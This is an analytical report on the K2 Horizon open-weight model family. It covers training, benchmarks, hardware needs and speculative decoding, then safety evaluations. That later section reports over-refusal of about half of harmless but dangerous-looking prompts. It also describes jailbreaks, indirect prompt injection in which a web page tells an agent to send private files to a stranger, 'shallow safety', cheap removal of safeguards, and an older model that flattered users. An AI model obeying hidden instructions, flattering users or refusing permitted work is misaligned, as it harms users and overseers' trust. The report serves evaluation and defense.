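The loss is large while the model still gives the rejected token a higher probability than the chosen one. It reaches zero at Δ = 2, when the chosen token is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the rejected one, and the pair then stops affecting training. A second term penalizes changes to the scores of all other tokens. The scores of the chosen and rejected tokens can change by up to 0.5 without penalty, and the penalty for larger changes is mild.

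Using several chosen tokens matters because promoting only one could replace one overused word with another. The more common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises only one per example. When Paech and colleagues used both methods to remove clichés from a 12B model, FTPO removed 83–92% of them and kept writing quality within 1% of the original, while DPO removed 80–82% and lowered writing quality by 6 to 15 points.

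Liquid AI found that training with FTPO for too long often created new loops, so developers stop early. For the Jais models, IFM stopped once about 35% of the chosen tokens had become more likely than the rejected one.

### What FTPO changed

The K2 Team reports that FTPO "almost entirely removes runaway generations" and leaves standard benchmark scores about the same, but it gives no loop rates for K2 Horizon. *Jais 3* gives loop rates for the Arabic models. The table shows the share of answers that contained a loop, averaged over three fairly low temperatures.

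| Arabic model | After fine-tuning | After FTPO | Final model, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jais 3 0.9B | 31.1% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Jais 3 3.7B | 15.9% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Jais 3 7B | 14.1% | 1.5% | 1.1% |

These rates suggest that FTPO works well on K2 Horizon's architecture, but fine-tuning the small models may bring the loops back. The Jais team started from K2 Horizon's final checkpoints, which for the 3.7B and 7B should already have had FTPO, yet loops were common again after further training.

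The K2 Team saw the largest gains on agent tasks, where one endless reply can stall a session. The 7B's score on Terminal-Bench rose from 39.1% on IFM's September model card to 44.6% in November. Some of that gain could be chance, since the November test had only three attempts at each of 89 tasks.

The published scores for the 7B and 3.7B therefore do not all come from the same weights. According to the K2 Team, the Terminal-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam scores come from the later checkpoints, after FTPO. Three of the 7B's other scores also rose between September and November without an explanation: SWE-bench Verified from 70.6% to 72.4%, SciCode from 31.6% to 33.6%, and HMMT from 73.3% to 77.8%. The 7B's large leads do not depend on the later scores, because it was already far ahead on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench in September.

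Loops may have lowered the rivals' scores too. When Liquid AI tested Qwen3.5-4B at temperature zero, 22.9% of its answers contained loops. FTPO reduced this to 1%, and the model's benchmark scores rose markedly. The effect would be smaller at the higher temperatures typical of benchmark tests, but part of the 3.7B's lead over Qwen3.5-4B could come from looping, which Qwen's users can now fix.

### The 0.9B model's results

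| Benchmark | K2 Horizon 0.9B | MiniCPM5 1B | Qwen3.5-0.8B | Qwen3.5-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (short programs) | 79.9 | 65.2 | 16.5 | 75.6 |
| MBPP+ (short programs) | 68.0 | 60.6 | 35.4 | 67.7 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 37.4 | 33.5 | 6.6 | 29.8 |
| AIME 2026 | 48.5 | 40.4 | 0.2 | 38.8 |
| HMMT February 2026 | 25.8 | 23.3 | 0.6 | 22.7 |
| BFCL v4 | 28.0 | 25.2 | 25.3 | 43.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 27.3 | 26.3 | 11.9 | 54.9 |
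| Humanity's Last Exam | 5.4 | 6.5 | 1.1 | 2.6 |

In programming and mathematics, the 0.9B beats even Qwen3.5-2B, which is about twice its size. MiniCPM5 1B is a more useful comparison than Qwen3.5-0.8B, which is much smaller and scores close to zero in mathematics. The 0.9B's lead over MiniCPM5 is solid in programming but less so in mathematics. It is eight points ahead on AIME 2026, but IFM's September model card, *K2-Horizon-0.9B-GGUF*, shows a lead of only 1.3 points on AIME 2025, equivalent to less than half a question.

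The other two parts of MBZUAI's claim are weaker. The 0.9B scores 27.3% on GPQA Diamond, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers, and it trails MiniCPM5 on Humanity's Last Exam. For tool use, the K2 Team gives only the 0.9B's BFCL score, which is less than three points above those of the two rivals of similar size and far below Qwen3.5-2B's. The K2 Team reports no 0.9B results for SWE-bench, Terminal-Bench or τ³-Banking, the tests on which the larger K2 Horizon models do best.

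### How IFM trained the 0.9B model

The 0.9B model was trained differently from the start. It has a vocabulary of about 64,000 tokens and was pre-trained on 5.0T tokens, then mid-trained on about 0.6T. Its post-training took 3.6 days, compared with about two weeks for the 7B.

IFM first tried its usual reinforcement learning in mathematics, but the model's entropy collapsed. Entropy measures how varied a model's choices are. If p is the probability of each possible next token, then

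H = −Σ p log p,

which is zero when the model is certain of one token. Nearly identical attempts at a problem get the same score, which leaves reinforcement learning nothing to compare. The 0.9B model's performance got worse as well.

IFM's solution was to alternate between the two subjects, training the model on mathematics, then coding, then mathematics and coding again. After the first coding stage, the model's mathematics could improve again. The K2 Team does not explain why, but the new kind of task may have made the model's answers more varied again.

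Mixing the subjects in every batch might have worked even better. The Jais team compared the two approaches on its 3.7B model, using the same amount of data for each skill. Training on one skill at a time raised the model's AIME 2025 score by 6.7 points, while mixed training raised it by 25.4. One-at-a-time training also lowered its school mathematics score by about ten points. But the team ran each version only once and, unlike IFM with the 0.9B, never returned to a skill.

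From the last coding checkpoint, IFM trained two more experts, one for science and related subjects and one for following instructions. It merged them by task arithmetic, which adds each expert's changes to the original weights, and then used multi-teacher on-policy distillation in place of fine-tuning. In this method, the model being trained (the student) writes its own answer, and a teacher for that subject shows how likely it would have been to choose each token. Training then moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. A common version minimizes, at every position in the answer,

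Σ p_student · log(p_student / p_teacher),

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens.

The student thus gets feedback on every token, whereas reinforcement learning gives it one score for a whole attempt. It also gets feedback on its own mistakes, which it would not get by only copying a teacher's finished answers. IFM lists teachers for mathematics and code, for science and related subjects, and for following instructions. These match the experts IFM had just trained, so the teachers were probably earlier versions of the 0.9B model.

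Post-training raised the 0.9B model's AIME 2026 score from 12.3% to 48.5% but left its GPQA Diamond score near chance. This is consistent with the model learning to reason better without learning much more science. IFM does not mention using FTPO on this model, although the Arabic version had the most loops before FTPO.

### Tests by outsiders

No independent organization appears to have published a broad set of benchmark scores for the three small models. MindStudio's *K2 Horizon Tested Locally*, a company blog post about the September release, describes an informal trial of the 0.9B, 7B and unfinished 32B models. None of them produced a working web page with an animated kebab grill, and they failed to save files through vLLM's tool-calling feature. They translated well into major European languages but wrote garbled text in Bengali, Swahili and Tamil.

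One coding prompt is weak evidence of overall ability, and vLLM may have caused the problem with saving files. The poor translations are less surprising, since IFM's model cards list only English, plus Chinese for the 0.9B. The trial also predates the 7B's anti-loop checkpoint, so the results may not apply to the current version.

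## What does it take to run the models?

The smallest model could run on a phone, while the flagship needs a server with eight GPUs. Using the full 512K context takes far more memory than the file sizes suggest, and more than nearly any laptop has. IFM's Uno adapter makes the 7B model about 2.2 times as fast for a single user, rather than the three times reported in the September coverage.

### Memory for the weights and the context

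IFM stores each weight as a 16-bit number, or two bytes, so a model's file size in gigabytes is about twice its parameter count in billions. The model also needs memory for its cache of keys and values, which grows with every token. In each of its 36 layers, the 7B model stores 8 keys and 8 values per token, each with 128 numbers:

2 × 8 × 128 × 36 = 73,728 numbers, or about 147 kB at 16 bits.

A full context of 524,288 tokens therefore needs about 77 GB, on top of 18 GB for the weights.

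The table gives the K2 Team's file sizes and the number of Nvidia H200 GPUs (141 GB of memory each) in SGLang's instructions. The cache sizes come from the formula above.

| Model | Weights | Cache per token | Cache at full context | Total | H200 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 2.2 GB | 57 kB | 7.5 GB (128K) | 10 GB | 1 |
| 3.7B | 10 GB | 147 kB | 77 GB | 87 GB | 1 |
| 7B | 18 GB | 147 kB | 77 GB | 95 GB | 1 |
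| 32B | 70 GB | 262 kB | 137 GB | 207 GB | 2 |
| 36B-A4B | 75 GB | 197 kB | 103 GB | 178 GB | 2 |
| 375B-A23B | 758 GB | 250 kB | 131 GB | 889 GB | 8 |

Quoted memory requirements often allow only a short context. vLLM lists 84 GB for the 32B model, which leaves about 14 GB for the cache, enough for at most 55,000 tokens.

### Half a million tokens on a laptop

MBZUAI described the 32B model as built for heavy use on laptops, and IFM advertises the 512K context window on the model card for the laptop version of the 7B. But with a full context, the 32B needs about 207 GB of memory, more than laptops have, and the 7B would fit only on the few laptops with 128 GB. Compressing the 7B's weights to 4 bits saves about 12 GB but doesn't shrink the 77 GB cache.

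On a laptop with 16 GB of memory, the compressed 7B would take up about 5.5 GB. If the operating system and other programs need another 5 GB, the rest can hold about 37,000 tokens of context. A laptop with 32 GB could hold nearly 150,000.

Long contexts also slow generation. To generate one token, the computer reads nearly all of the 7B's weights (16 GB) and the whole cache. At full context they total 93 GB, almost six times as much as at the start, so generation could be almost six times slower. The K2 Team found that every model slowed substantially as the context grew, and is working on a way to compress the cache.

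The 36B-A4B model suits a laptop better than the 32B does because it reads about a sixth as much weight data per token. A 4-bit version generated 59.6 tokens per second on a Mac Studio desktop with an M4 Max chip and used at most 26.5 GB of memory.

### What compression costs in accuracy

Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits. Groups of weights share a scale, a number that stretches the few available values to fit the group. IFM's 23 quantized builds are:

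- four in FP8, an 8-bit format for Nvidia GPUs (375B, 36B-A4B, 32B and 7B);
- two in NVFP4, a 4-bit format for Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs (375B and 32B);
- five in GGUF, for personal computers (all except the 375B);
- twelve in MLX, for Apple computers (36B-A4B, 7B, 3.7B and 0.9B, in three versions each).

Each GGUF build has files at six levels of precision. The table shows average scores on seven benchmarks for some of them, in percent.

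| Model | Original, 16-bit | 8-bit | 5-bit (Q5_K_M) | 4-bit (Q4_K_M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36B-A4B | 85.3 | 85.6 | 85.6 | 85.6 |
| 32B | 84.7 | 85.5 | 84.7 | 85.4 |
| 7B | 79.4 | 79.7 | 80.1 | 77.3 |
| 3.7B | 73.2 | 71.4 | 71.8 | 66.3 |
| 0.9B | 58.8 | 57.9 | 56.7 | 53.5 |

Compression hurts the smallest models most, which are the ones meant for devices with little memory. About 5.5 GB of memory is enough for either the 3.7B model at 8 bits or the 7B model at 4 bits, and the 7B scores six points higher.

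For the flagship, IFM compressed only the routed experts, which hold 97% of the parameters. This reduces the weights from 758 GB to 391 GB in FP8 or 230 GB in NVFP4. The average score on the seven benchmarks was 91.7% for the original, 91.8% for FP8 and 91.2% for NVFP4. Compressing attention and the other layers to FP8 as well lowered accuracy in IFM's test and would have saved only about 6 GB more.

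NVFP4 also rounds the numbers that pass through the network, using a scale that IFM set in advance from sample text. An expert the router seldom picks would process little of this text, so the scale might be too small for its largest inputs. IFM therefore sent every sample token through all 192 experts.

The K2 Team attributes a 0.74-point drop on three of the benchmarks to this rounding, because the drop disappeared when the team rounded only the weights. But the version with only the weights rounded scored 0.75 points higher than the uncompressed model, presumably by chance. The drop could also be due to chance, since each figure comes from a single run.

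Little evidence exists on how compression affects agents. The K2 Team reports no agent tests of the compressed flagship. The 7B model in FP8 scored two points lower than the original on Terminal-Bench and one point higher on τ³-Banking. The team also cautions that its tests used short contexts and so do not establish accuracy near the 512K limit.

### How Uno generates several tokens at once

A language model normally generates one token per pass through the network. Each pass spends most of its time reading weights from memory, so processing several tokens in one pass takes only a little longer than processing one. But the model needs each token before it can compute the next.

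Uno gets around this by guessing several tokens and then checking them:

1. **Draft.** The program adds a few random tokens to the end of the text. In one pass, a small adapter (a set of extra weights) helps the model replace them all with plausible tokens. Turning random noise into text like this is called diffusion. The model computes the first new token without the adapter, so that token needs no checking.
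2. **Check.** In a second pass, the original model computes its own probabilities for every drafted position, with the adapter switched off.
3. **Accept or replace.** Going from left to right, the program keeps each drafted token with probability min(1, p/q), where p is the original model's probability for that token and q is the probability in the draft. At the first rejection, it draws a replacement and discards the rest of the draft. The replacement's probabilities are proportional to p − q, counting only tokens for which p is larger.
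4. **Continue.** If the program keeps the whole draft, it draws one extra token from the second pass. It then starts a new draft.

Suppose the original model gives "cat" a probability of 60% and "dog" 40%, while the draft gives them 80% and 20%. The draft proposes "cat" 80% of the time, and the program keeps it in 0.6/0.8 = 75% of those cases, which is 60% of all cases. The draft proposes "dog" the other 20% of the time, and the program always keeps it. In the remaining 20% of cases, the program rejects "cat" and always replaces it with "dog". The result is 60% "cat" and 40% "dog", as in the original model.

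The same holds for any number of tokens. A token comes from the draft with probability min(p, q) and as a replacement with probability max(p − q, 0), which add up to p. A poor draft therefore slows Uno down but doesn't change the output distribution. Two runs can still produce different text, as they can without Uno.

Other systems do the same with a separate, smaller draft model, a method called speculative decoding. Uno's draft uses the original model's weights and cache, which saves memory.

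### How IFM trained the adapter

The adapter adds a correction to each weight matrix in attention and the feed-forward networks:

W = W_base + (256/128) · U · D.

U and D are narrow matrices with an inner width of 128, so they have far fewer parameters than W_base. In the 7B model, they add up to about 0.35B parameters, or 5% of the backbone.

IFM froze the model and trained only the adapter, on 7B tokens from its fine-tuning data. After each text, the training program placed a copy with the tokens replaced by random ones, and divided the copy into blocks. Given only the real text before each block, the adapter learned to predict, in one pass, the original model's probabilities on the corresponding real text. Blocks grew from two tokens to eight during training.

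The training objective combines a standard distillation loss with the total difference between the two sets of probabilities, which determines how often the program rejects a token. The second part alone seems to work almost as well as the two combined. In *Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion*, Sahoo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested both parts on an adapter for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. The second part alone gave 2.39 tokens per pass, compared with 2.23 for distillation alone and 2.40 for the best combination.

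Training the 7B's adapter took 3,840 GPU-hours (60 hours on 64 H200 GPUs), about 0.6% of the estimate for pre-training the model. The adapter can also speed up reinforcement learning, where models spend much of their time generating attempts. Sahoo and colleagues report that it made this training up to 40% faster, and that its tokens per pass fell by only 6% even though the model's weights had changed.

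### How much faster the models get

The K2 Team measured the speed on one H200 GPU with inputs of 1,024 tokens and outputs of 8,192.

| Model | Requests at once | Tokens per second with Uno | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 1 | 405 | 2.2× |
| 7B | 64 | 5,255 | 1.5× |
| 0.9B | 1 | 681 | 1.2× |
| 0.9B | 64 | 11,848 | 1.2× |

When the GPU handles one request, it has spare computing power, so Uno drafts 16-token blocks and checks up to 32 alternative beginnings. When the GPU handles 64 requests at once, Uno drafts four-token blocks with no alternatives.

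For individual tasks, the K2 Team reports only the average number of tokens per pass. Ordinary decoding always produces one.

| Benchmark | 7B, one request | 7B, 64 requests | 0.9B, one request | 0.9B, 64 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 4.2 | 2.0 | 1.64 | 1.46 |
| HumanEval | 3.4 | 1.9 | 1.86 | 1.56 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 3.1 | 2.2 | – | – |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 2.7 | 2.1 | – | – |
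| τ³-Banking | 2.7 | 1.8 | – | – |
| AIME 2026 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.71 | 1.46 |
| Average of all benchmarks tested | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.73 | 1.50 |

Uno is also faster than other methods that preserve the output distribution, but only slightly on a busy server. On Qwen3-8B with one request, Sahoo and colleagues measured 445 tokens per second for Uno, 370 for DFlash and 284 for EAGLE-3. At the largest batch size, Uno was 7% faster than DFlash.

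### Why September's coverage reported a threefold gain

The threefold speed-up reported in Middle East AI News came from MBZUAI's announcement. Sahoo and colleagues also mention speed-ups of "up to 3×" in their abstract, but they measured 2.5 times for Qwen3-8B and 2.2 times for IFM's 7B. They also write that the 7B is more than twice as fast at all batch sizes, although they measured only 1.5 times with 64 requests.

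The threefold figure may come from counting tokens per pass. The September model card, IFM's *K2-Horizon-7B-Uno* (2026), gives an average of 2.71 tokens per pass, and 3.08 for SWE-bench Verified. These counts overstate the speed-up, because a pass that drafts or checks many tokens takes longer than an ordinary one. The card and the K2 Team both give 405 tokens per second for a single request, so the software had not become slower by November.

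### Uno-Plus for the flagship

IFM first released Uno adapters only for the 0.9B and 7B models. It published one for the flagship on 6 December, according to Local Model Watch's *「K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-Uno-Plus」テキスト生成モデル* (2026).

The original Uno picks each drafted token independently of the tokens it picks for other positions. If the text could continue with either "New York" or "San Francisco", it might draft "New Francisco". Uno-Plus adds a small module that adjusts the choice at each position based on the drafted tokens before it. As with Uno, the original model checks every draft, so the output distribution should stay the same.

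On a server with eight H200 GPUs, IFM measured these average speed-ups across five benchmarks:

| Requests at once | 1 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up | 1.68× | 1.30× | 1.42× | 1.42× | 1.35× |

The gains were smaller on SPEED-Bench, a separate test, at 1.35 to 1.43 times for one request and 1.04 to 1.24 times for several. All these figures come from IFM's model card.

The flagship's experts probably limit the gain. Each token uses 8 of a layer's 192 routed experts, so eight drafted tokens can use up to 64, and the GPUs have to read the weights of every expert used. This may also explain the dip at eight requests, where ordinary decoding needs at most 64 experts per layer but drafting eight tokens for each request could require nearly all 192. With 64 requests, ordinary decoding already uses most of the experts, so drafting adds few more.

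### Software, hosts and prices

vLLM and SGLang can run all six models on servers. SGLang's instructions cover only the 16-bit versions on H200 GPUs, and users have to install it from source code. They must also switch on tool calling, which agents need. For the flagship's FP8 version, IFM says that users must assign whole experts to different GPUs, because splitting each expert across four or eight would break up the blocks of weights that share a scale.

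The GGUF files run on personal computers in llama.cpp and applications based on it, such as Ollama and LM Studio. In September, IFM offered the 7B in this format only at full precision, and running it required IFM's own version of llama.cpp.

Uno needs software that can switch the adapter on and off within a pass. IFM provides this for SGLang and for Nano-vLLM, a smaller program that it used for its speed tests. The adapter's page also has generic instructions for PEFT, a common adapter library. A user who follows only those would probably apply the adapter to every token without checking, which would change the model's output.

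Users should limit the length of answers, whichever software they use. In SGLang's tests on school mathematics, 6.9% of the 0.9B model's answers and 4–5% of the 3.7B model's reached the limit of 32,768 tokens.

MBZUAI named Compass, Cerebras, AWS and Nebius as hosting partners at the launch, and Baseten lists the smallest model (*K2-Horizon-0.9B*). In late October, Artificial Analysis tracked a free service for the flagship that generated 119 tokens per second, against a median of 75 for large open-weight models, but took 17 seconds to produce the first token, against a median of about two. Published prices are scarce, and LLM Reference's *K2 Horizon 375B A23B* had no provider prices for the model. The median price of similar models was $0.30 per million input tokens and $1.15 per million output tokens.

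Renting eight H200s to run the flagship would cost about $28–55 an hour at Hyperbolic's list prices, or $20,000–40,000 a month. The server can handle many short requests at once but very few long ones. In IFM's SPEED-Bench test, the cache filled up at about 51 requests of roughly 20,000 tokens each. That total of about a million tokens would hold two conversations at the full 512K tokens.

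## How safe are the models, and what does full openness do to the risk?

In IFM's chat tests, the K2 Horizon flagship refused nearly all plainly harmful requests. As an agent, it gave usable help on 42% of malicious tasks. IFM built the models mainly for agent work, but based on its own tests, it advises against using any of them as unattended agents. Anyone can remove the safeguards from published weights, and publishing the data as well adds little to that risk. The added risk of misuse is probably small, because people can already download stronger models.

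### Harmful requests in chat

The K2 Team gave each model 88 English tests from 65 published datasets and collected 16,458 answers per model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra graded the answers. It had to identify any harmful content before comparing the answer with the request, so that an answer could not pass just by opening with a disclaimer.

The table compares the flagship's scores, out of 100, with those of its predecessor. A jailbreak is a prompt that disguises a harmful request to get past a model's safeguards.

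| Area | K2 Horizon 375B | K2-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting jailbreaks | 91.8 | 96.7 |
| Cybersecurity and privacy | 82.8 | 91.1 |
| Answering harmless requests | 80.0 | 63.7 |
| Average of all tests | 90.1 | 90.1 |

K2 Horizon scored 97.6 for refusing plainly harmful requests, higher than Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Among direct requests, it did worst on cyberattacks, scoring 76.0. It scored only 70–74 on tests of hidden instructions, attempts to extract secrets, and jailbreaks that give the model a persona. K2-V2 resisted attacks better than K2 Horizon but refused many more harmless requests. K2 Horizon still refuses about half of the prompts in two sets of harmless questions that look dangerous.

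The refusal score falls gradually as the models get smaller, to 87.3 for the 0.9B model. The smallest models decline more in recognizing physical hazards, getting facts right and avoiding sycophancy. The flagship's main weaknesses are about equally bad at every size, so the K2 Team attributes them to the training recipe.

These scores are probably optimistic, because IFM tried each prompt once and a real attacker can keep rewording a request. If every attempt had an independent 8.2% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once with probability

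1 − 0.918¹⁰ ≈ 57%.

Real attempts are not independent, so this is only a rough illustration.

IFM also tested models on 200 adversarial requests about UAE government bodies, the royal family, NGOs and infrastructure. The flagship refused 99.5%, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each refused 96%. The K2 Team suggests the other models lacked the regional context to recognize some requests as harmful. It does not print the requests, so readers cannot judge whether all were harmful or some were merely unwelcome to the authorities. On a separate set of leading questions about controversial UAE subjects, the flagship declined 12% and answered 71% with full neutrality.

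### Malicious tasks for agents

The agent tests had 254 malicious tasks and 57 harmless ones. The models could use a browser, files, a terminal and other tools inside a sandbox. For most tasks, OpenAI's much older GPT-4o read the full record and rated the harm from 0 to 3, where 2 or 3 means the agent gave usable help. The table shows percentages.

| Result | K2 Horizon 375B | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
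|---|---|---|---|---|
| No usable help, direct requests (194 tasks) | 66.0 | 77.3 | 74.7 | 65.5 |
| No usable help, hidden instructions (40 tasks) | 37.5 | 55.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| No usable help, all malicious tasks | 58.3 | 71.6 | 65.4 | 58.7 |
| Full refusal, all malicious tasks | 46.9 | 62.2 | 57.5 | 49.6 |
| Harmless tasks completed | 86.0 | 77.2 | 89.5 | 86.0 |
| Harmless tasks refused | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

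Each model attempted each task once, so the flagship's overall figure has a standard error of about three points. GLM-5.2 is clearly safer, but the seven-point gap to Kimi K3 is less certain.

The flagship did worst on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a web page containing hidden instructions to send private files to a stranger. The flagship gave the attacker usable help in 25 of 40 prompt injection tasks, and the harm reached the highest level in 22 of those. It fully refused only one task, but the refusal count is less informative here because an ideal agent would ignore the hidden instructions and finish the user's task.

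The flagship was also better at recognizing harmful wording than harmful actions. It refused 84.3% of direct requests in the general category, where the intent is usually explicit. It refused only 30.0% of malicious file tasks, while GLM-5.2 refused 85.0% of them. The flagship refused 23.1% of requests to run malicious code, and the other models did about as badly. The K2 Team calls this pattern "shallow safety", meaning that the model responds more to the wording of an attack than to what an action would do. Such a model might refuse to "steal" a file but copy it to an unknown server when told to "back it up".

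Smaller models are not reliably safer or more dangerous. The 32B model avoided giving usable help on 59.1% of malicious tasks, about the same as the flagship, but it completed only 66.7% of the harmless ones. Some of its apparent safety is therefore probably due to being unable to do the tasks.

The K2 Team concludes that the 375B, 32B and 36B-A4B models appear suitable for chat, provided they are tested for the particular application and used with external safeguards. It recommends narrower uses for the 3.7B and 0.9B and does not place the 7B in either group. For agents, it recommends human approval of consequential actions and restricted access to files and code.

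### Dangers that IFM did not test

IFM did not test the models for deception or persuasion, or for whether they could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It tested whether the models refuse to help with cyberattacks, but not how much a version that does not refuse could help a skilled attacker.

When anyone can modify a model, what it can do matters more than what it was trained to refuse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore recommends assessing open-weight models after malicious fine-tuning. The K2 Team reports no such test.

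### Safety data in training

Safety appears to have been a small part of the training. Of the 16.6 million examples that IFM converted from public fine-tuning datasets, about 175,000, or 1%, came from Nvidia's two safety datasets. The K2 Team does not say what share of the final mixture these examples made up. The K2-V2 conversations that IFM reused in pre-training also included some about safety. None of the flagship's five reinforcement-learning experts specialized in safety.

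For web text, the K2 Team describes filters for addresses, quality and personal information, but no filter for dangerous scientific knowledge.

### Training the models to admit ignorance

IFM describes its work on made-up facts in more detail. It built training examples as follows:

1. A language model wrote six factual questions about each passage from openly licensed sources, with answers and supporting quotations.
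2. Automatic checks removed questions that were unclear or had unsupported answers.
3. A language model marked questions as "I don't know" if the answer depended on a particular source or an unstated date, such as the calories in a product or a current statistic.
4. IFM generated four attempts at each question and kept those that were fully correct or declined to answer.

Keeping both kinds of attempt trains the model to answer when it has the facts and decline when it does not. During reinforcement learning, IFM also gave partial credit for declining.

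On AA-Omniscience, the flagship's share of wrong answers fell from

(100 − 23.5) × (1 − 0.151) ≈ 65%

before reinforcement learning to

(100 − 23.0) × (1 − 0.747) ≈ 19%

in the released model. The share of correct answers hardly changed, so the model mostly learned to decline questions that it would have answered wrongly. Fine-tuning probably did most of this, since the 32B and 36B-A4B models had no reinforcement learning and still declined about 70% of the questions they could not answer correctly. The improvement may be smaller in ordinary use, since IFM's examples used the benchmark's own prompt.

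### Why published weights are risky

Safety training mostly changes how a model responds, and further training can undo that change. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites older work in which researchers removed the safety training from the 70B version of Llama 2 for under $200. According to a survey cited in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026), modified models comply with 74–80% of unsafe requests, compared with 19% for the originals.

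Modified models are also common. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) counted 3,471 on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026. Output rose from about 89 to 338 a month after a new tool reduced the work to one command. Other users had repackaged each model an average of 2.4 times, mostly to run on ordinary computers, so deleting the original would not remove the copies. About 41% of the modified models had 3–8 billion parameters, a range that includes IFM's 3.7B and 7B models.

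These counts do not measure harm. 10a Labs classified a quarter of the 1,643 applications it found as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards and that the main concern is highly motivated attackers.

Developers also cannot recall released weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after outsiders found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not have withdrawn GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights are open. If IFM trains a new flagship that resists hidden instructions, copies of the current one will remain vulnerable until their users replace them. IFM also cannot monitor how people use those copies or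 stop them from switching off external filters.

### What researchers gain from openness

Outsiders can do a lot of safety research with only a model's final weights, because they can examine its internal calculations and test modified versions. Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous science of managing these risks also needs openness about methods and evaluations. Studies of other fully open models show what checkpoints and data can add.

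*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) uses checkpoints from every stage of training of Ai2's OLMo 2 to study when social bias emerges. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses OLMo 3 to test whether a model's explanations of its answers help people predict its behavior. The results suggest that post-training may make the explanations more useful, but the researchers caution that other model families might behave differently. K2 Horizon could provide a comparison.

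The checkpoints of IFM's 7B are less suitable for studying early learning. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) used about 20 checkpoints from the first 1T tokens of training for each model, including LLM360's Amber and CrystalCoder. The 7B has only about three in the same span, if its checkpoints are evenly spaced.

**Tracing a behavior to data.** *Watch the Weights* (2025) looked for patterns in how fine-tuning had changed OLMo's weights. Three of the patterns related to Midjourney, an image generator. In samples of 3,000 examples from each of two fine-tuning datasets, only three and four examples (0.10% and 0.13%) contained Midjourney content. Political content was far more common, at 1.7–3.7%, but matched none of the patterns. So a kind of text can leave a detectable pattern in the weights even when it is rare in the training data.

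Much of K2 Horizon's safety behavior probably comes from the later stages of training, whose data IFM has not published. Outsiders can read the public safety datasets that IFM processed, but they cannot see which examples it used or how often.

Researchers can also test a fix by changing the data and training again. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed text on dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful uses, from the data before pre-training. The models kept their general abilities, scored low on tests of knowledge related to biological threats, and resisted up to 300 million tokens of fine-tuning intended to restore that knowledge.

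That is strong resistance compared with ordinary safety training, but attackers could afford more. For a model the size of IFM's 7B, 300 million tokens would take about

6 × 6.95 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.25 × 10¹⁹ operations,

or nine GPU-hours on the assumptions used for IFM's training costs. Renting the GPU would cost about $30–60. Filtering does not always work, either. Casper and colleagues cite a test on GPT-OSS in which it was ineffective, and evidence that it works better for whole fields of science than for general tendencies such as toxicity.

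Full openness would make it easier to test a fix for K2 Horizon's weakness to hidden instructions. Researchers could start with the 3.7B model, since the weakness appears at every size. They could fine-tune one copy on examples of agents ignoring hidden instructions and another on ordinary agent tasks, then compare the two. They would also need to measure performance on harmless tasks, because a model that refuses everything would look safe too.

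### Separating the effects of weights and data

| Published material | Added help for misuse | Added value for research |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Use without supervision; removable safeguards | Tests of the finished model and its internal workings |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Versions from before post-training | Evidence of when a behavior appears |
| Training data | Little for most attackers | Possible causes of a behavior; controlled changes to the data |
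| Training code | Less engineering work | Closer repetition of IFM's methods |

Someone who wants a version of the flagship model without safeguards has little reason to train it from the released data. Pre-training would cost an estimated $5–10 million, while the finished weights are free and modifying them costs far less. The training code may save a capable group some work, but other open training programs exist.

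Releasing data matters more if a developer has protected a model by leaving dangerous text out of its training data. The release could undo that protection only if it included the removed text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences, on excluded virus genomes improved some of its dual-use abilities. A fully open developer that filters its data may therefore need to withhold the removed text while explaining how it chose what to remove. IFM describes no such filter, so its data release does not weaken one, but its models also lack that protection.

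### How much risk does K2 Horizon add?

The flagship probably adds little risk of deliberate misuse, because stronger open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were already available. GLM-5.2 refuses more malicious tasks than the flagship does, but this would not stop an attacker who can remove its safeguards.

The small models may add more risk, because the 7B is unusually good at agentic programming for its size and can run on a laptop, where no provider monitors its use. Even so, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.8-27B is far more capable and fits on a well-equipped personal computer. The comparison is least certain for biological and chemical weapons, because IFM ran no tests in those areas and general benchmarks are a poor substitute.

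Accidents are a more immediate concern. A user with no harmful intent could give the flagship access to email and private files, and a malicious web page could then make the agent act against the user's interests. People who choose K2 Horizon because it is fully open face this risk even though stronger models exist. Publishing the data does not create the weakness and may help outsiders find a fix, but the agent trajectories IFM has withheld would probably help more than the web text it has released.

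## Why does the United Arab Emirates fund fully open AI?

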